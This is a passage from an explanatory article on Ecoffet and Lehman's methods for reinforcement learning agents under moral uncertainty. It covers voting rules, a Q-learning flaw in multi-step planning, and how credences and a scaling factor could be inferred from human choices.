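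Deleting any action that is worse than another on every theory solves the problem here, but it would fail if the agent had even a slight credence in a third theory that recommended doomsday. Some such flaw is unavoidable, because a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that no voting rule without a dictator or an element of chance can both ignore irrelevant options and always respect unanimous preferences.

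### Planning with divided views

In another version, which takes several steps, a guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. Lying makes no difference on the utilitarian theory and is a minor wrong on the deontological one, so lying and then not pushing the man is pointless on both. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often did this anyway.

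Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow at every later step. The utilitarian values were therefore calculated as if the agent would push the man after lying, but the deontological vote was strong enough to prevent the push. Ecoffet and Lehman call this an illusion of control and avoid it by calculating each theory's action values from what the agent as a whole will actually do next. With that change, the agent only rarely lied without pushing, which they attribute to imperfect training.

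A delivery agent could make the same mistake. It might enter a narrow lane because the lane leads to the courtyard, then decide at the gate not to cross the courtyard. Taking the street from the start would have been better on both views.

The experiments expose the methods' flaws better than they show how well the methods would work in practice. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which variance voting never settles, because each policy changes the variances in a way that favours the other. But they trained each version only once, and Nash voting was often unstable, in which case they picked the result that seemed to represent it best. All the worlds were tiny, and the researchers wrote the moral scores themselves.

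### Where the credences and the scale could come from

Ecoffet and Lehman also set the credences by hand. They suggest that designers could use their own beliefs or survey the people affected. A survey would show how many people hold each view, but not the probability that the view is right. But their agents take the credences as an input and train on many different combinations, so designers can change the credences later without retraining.

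If the driver is divided between the relaxed and strict views and maximises expected choiceworthiness, the agent can't learn the credences and k separately from the driver's choices. Those choices depend only on k times the ratio of the two credences. A driver with a credence of 0.1 in the strict view and a k of 1 behaves just like one with a credence of 0.05 and a k of about 2.1. As with Alice and Bob, the difference matters once a new argument changes someone's credences.

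If we know the credences from another source, we could infer the scale from demonstrations. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking people what to do in various situations under moral uncertainty and inferring a common scale from their answers. In the courtyard example, we could vary how much risk the street adds. Suppose the driver reports a credence of 0.1 in the strict view. If k is 1, the driver should start crossing the courtyard once the street adds more than 0.58 units of risk. If k is 3, the driver should start only above 1.15 units.

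This works only if the learner knows which rule the driver uses to handle moral doubt. A driver who follows the more credible view will cross as soon as the street adds more than 0.2 units. A learner that assumes this driver maximises expected choiceworthiness will infer that k is zero. An agent that relies on this result will give the strict view no weight, even if the driver later finds it almost as plausible as the relaxed one.
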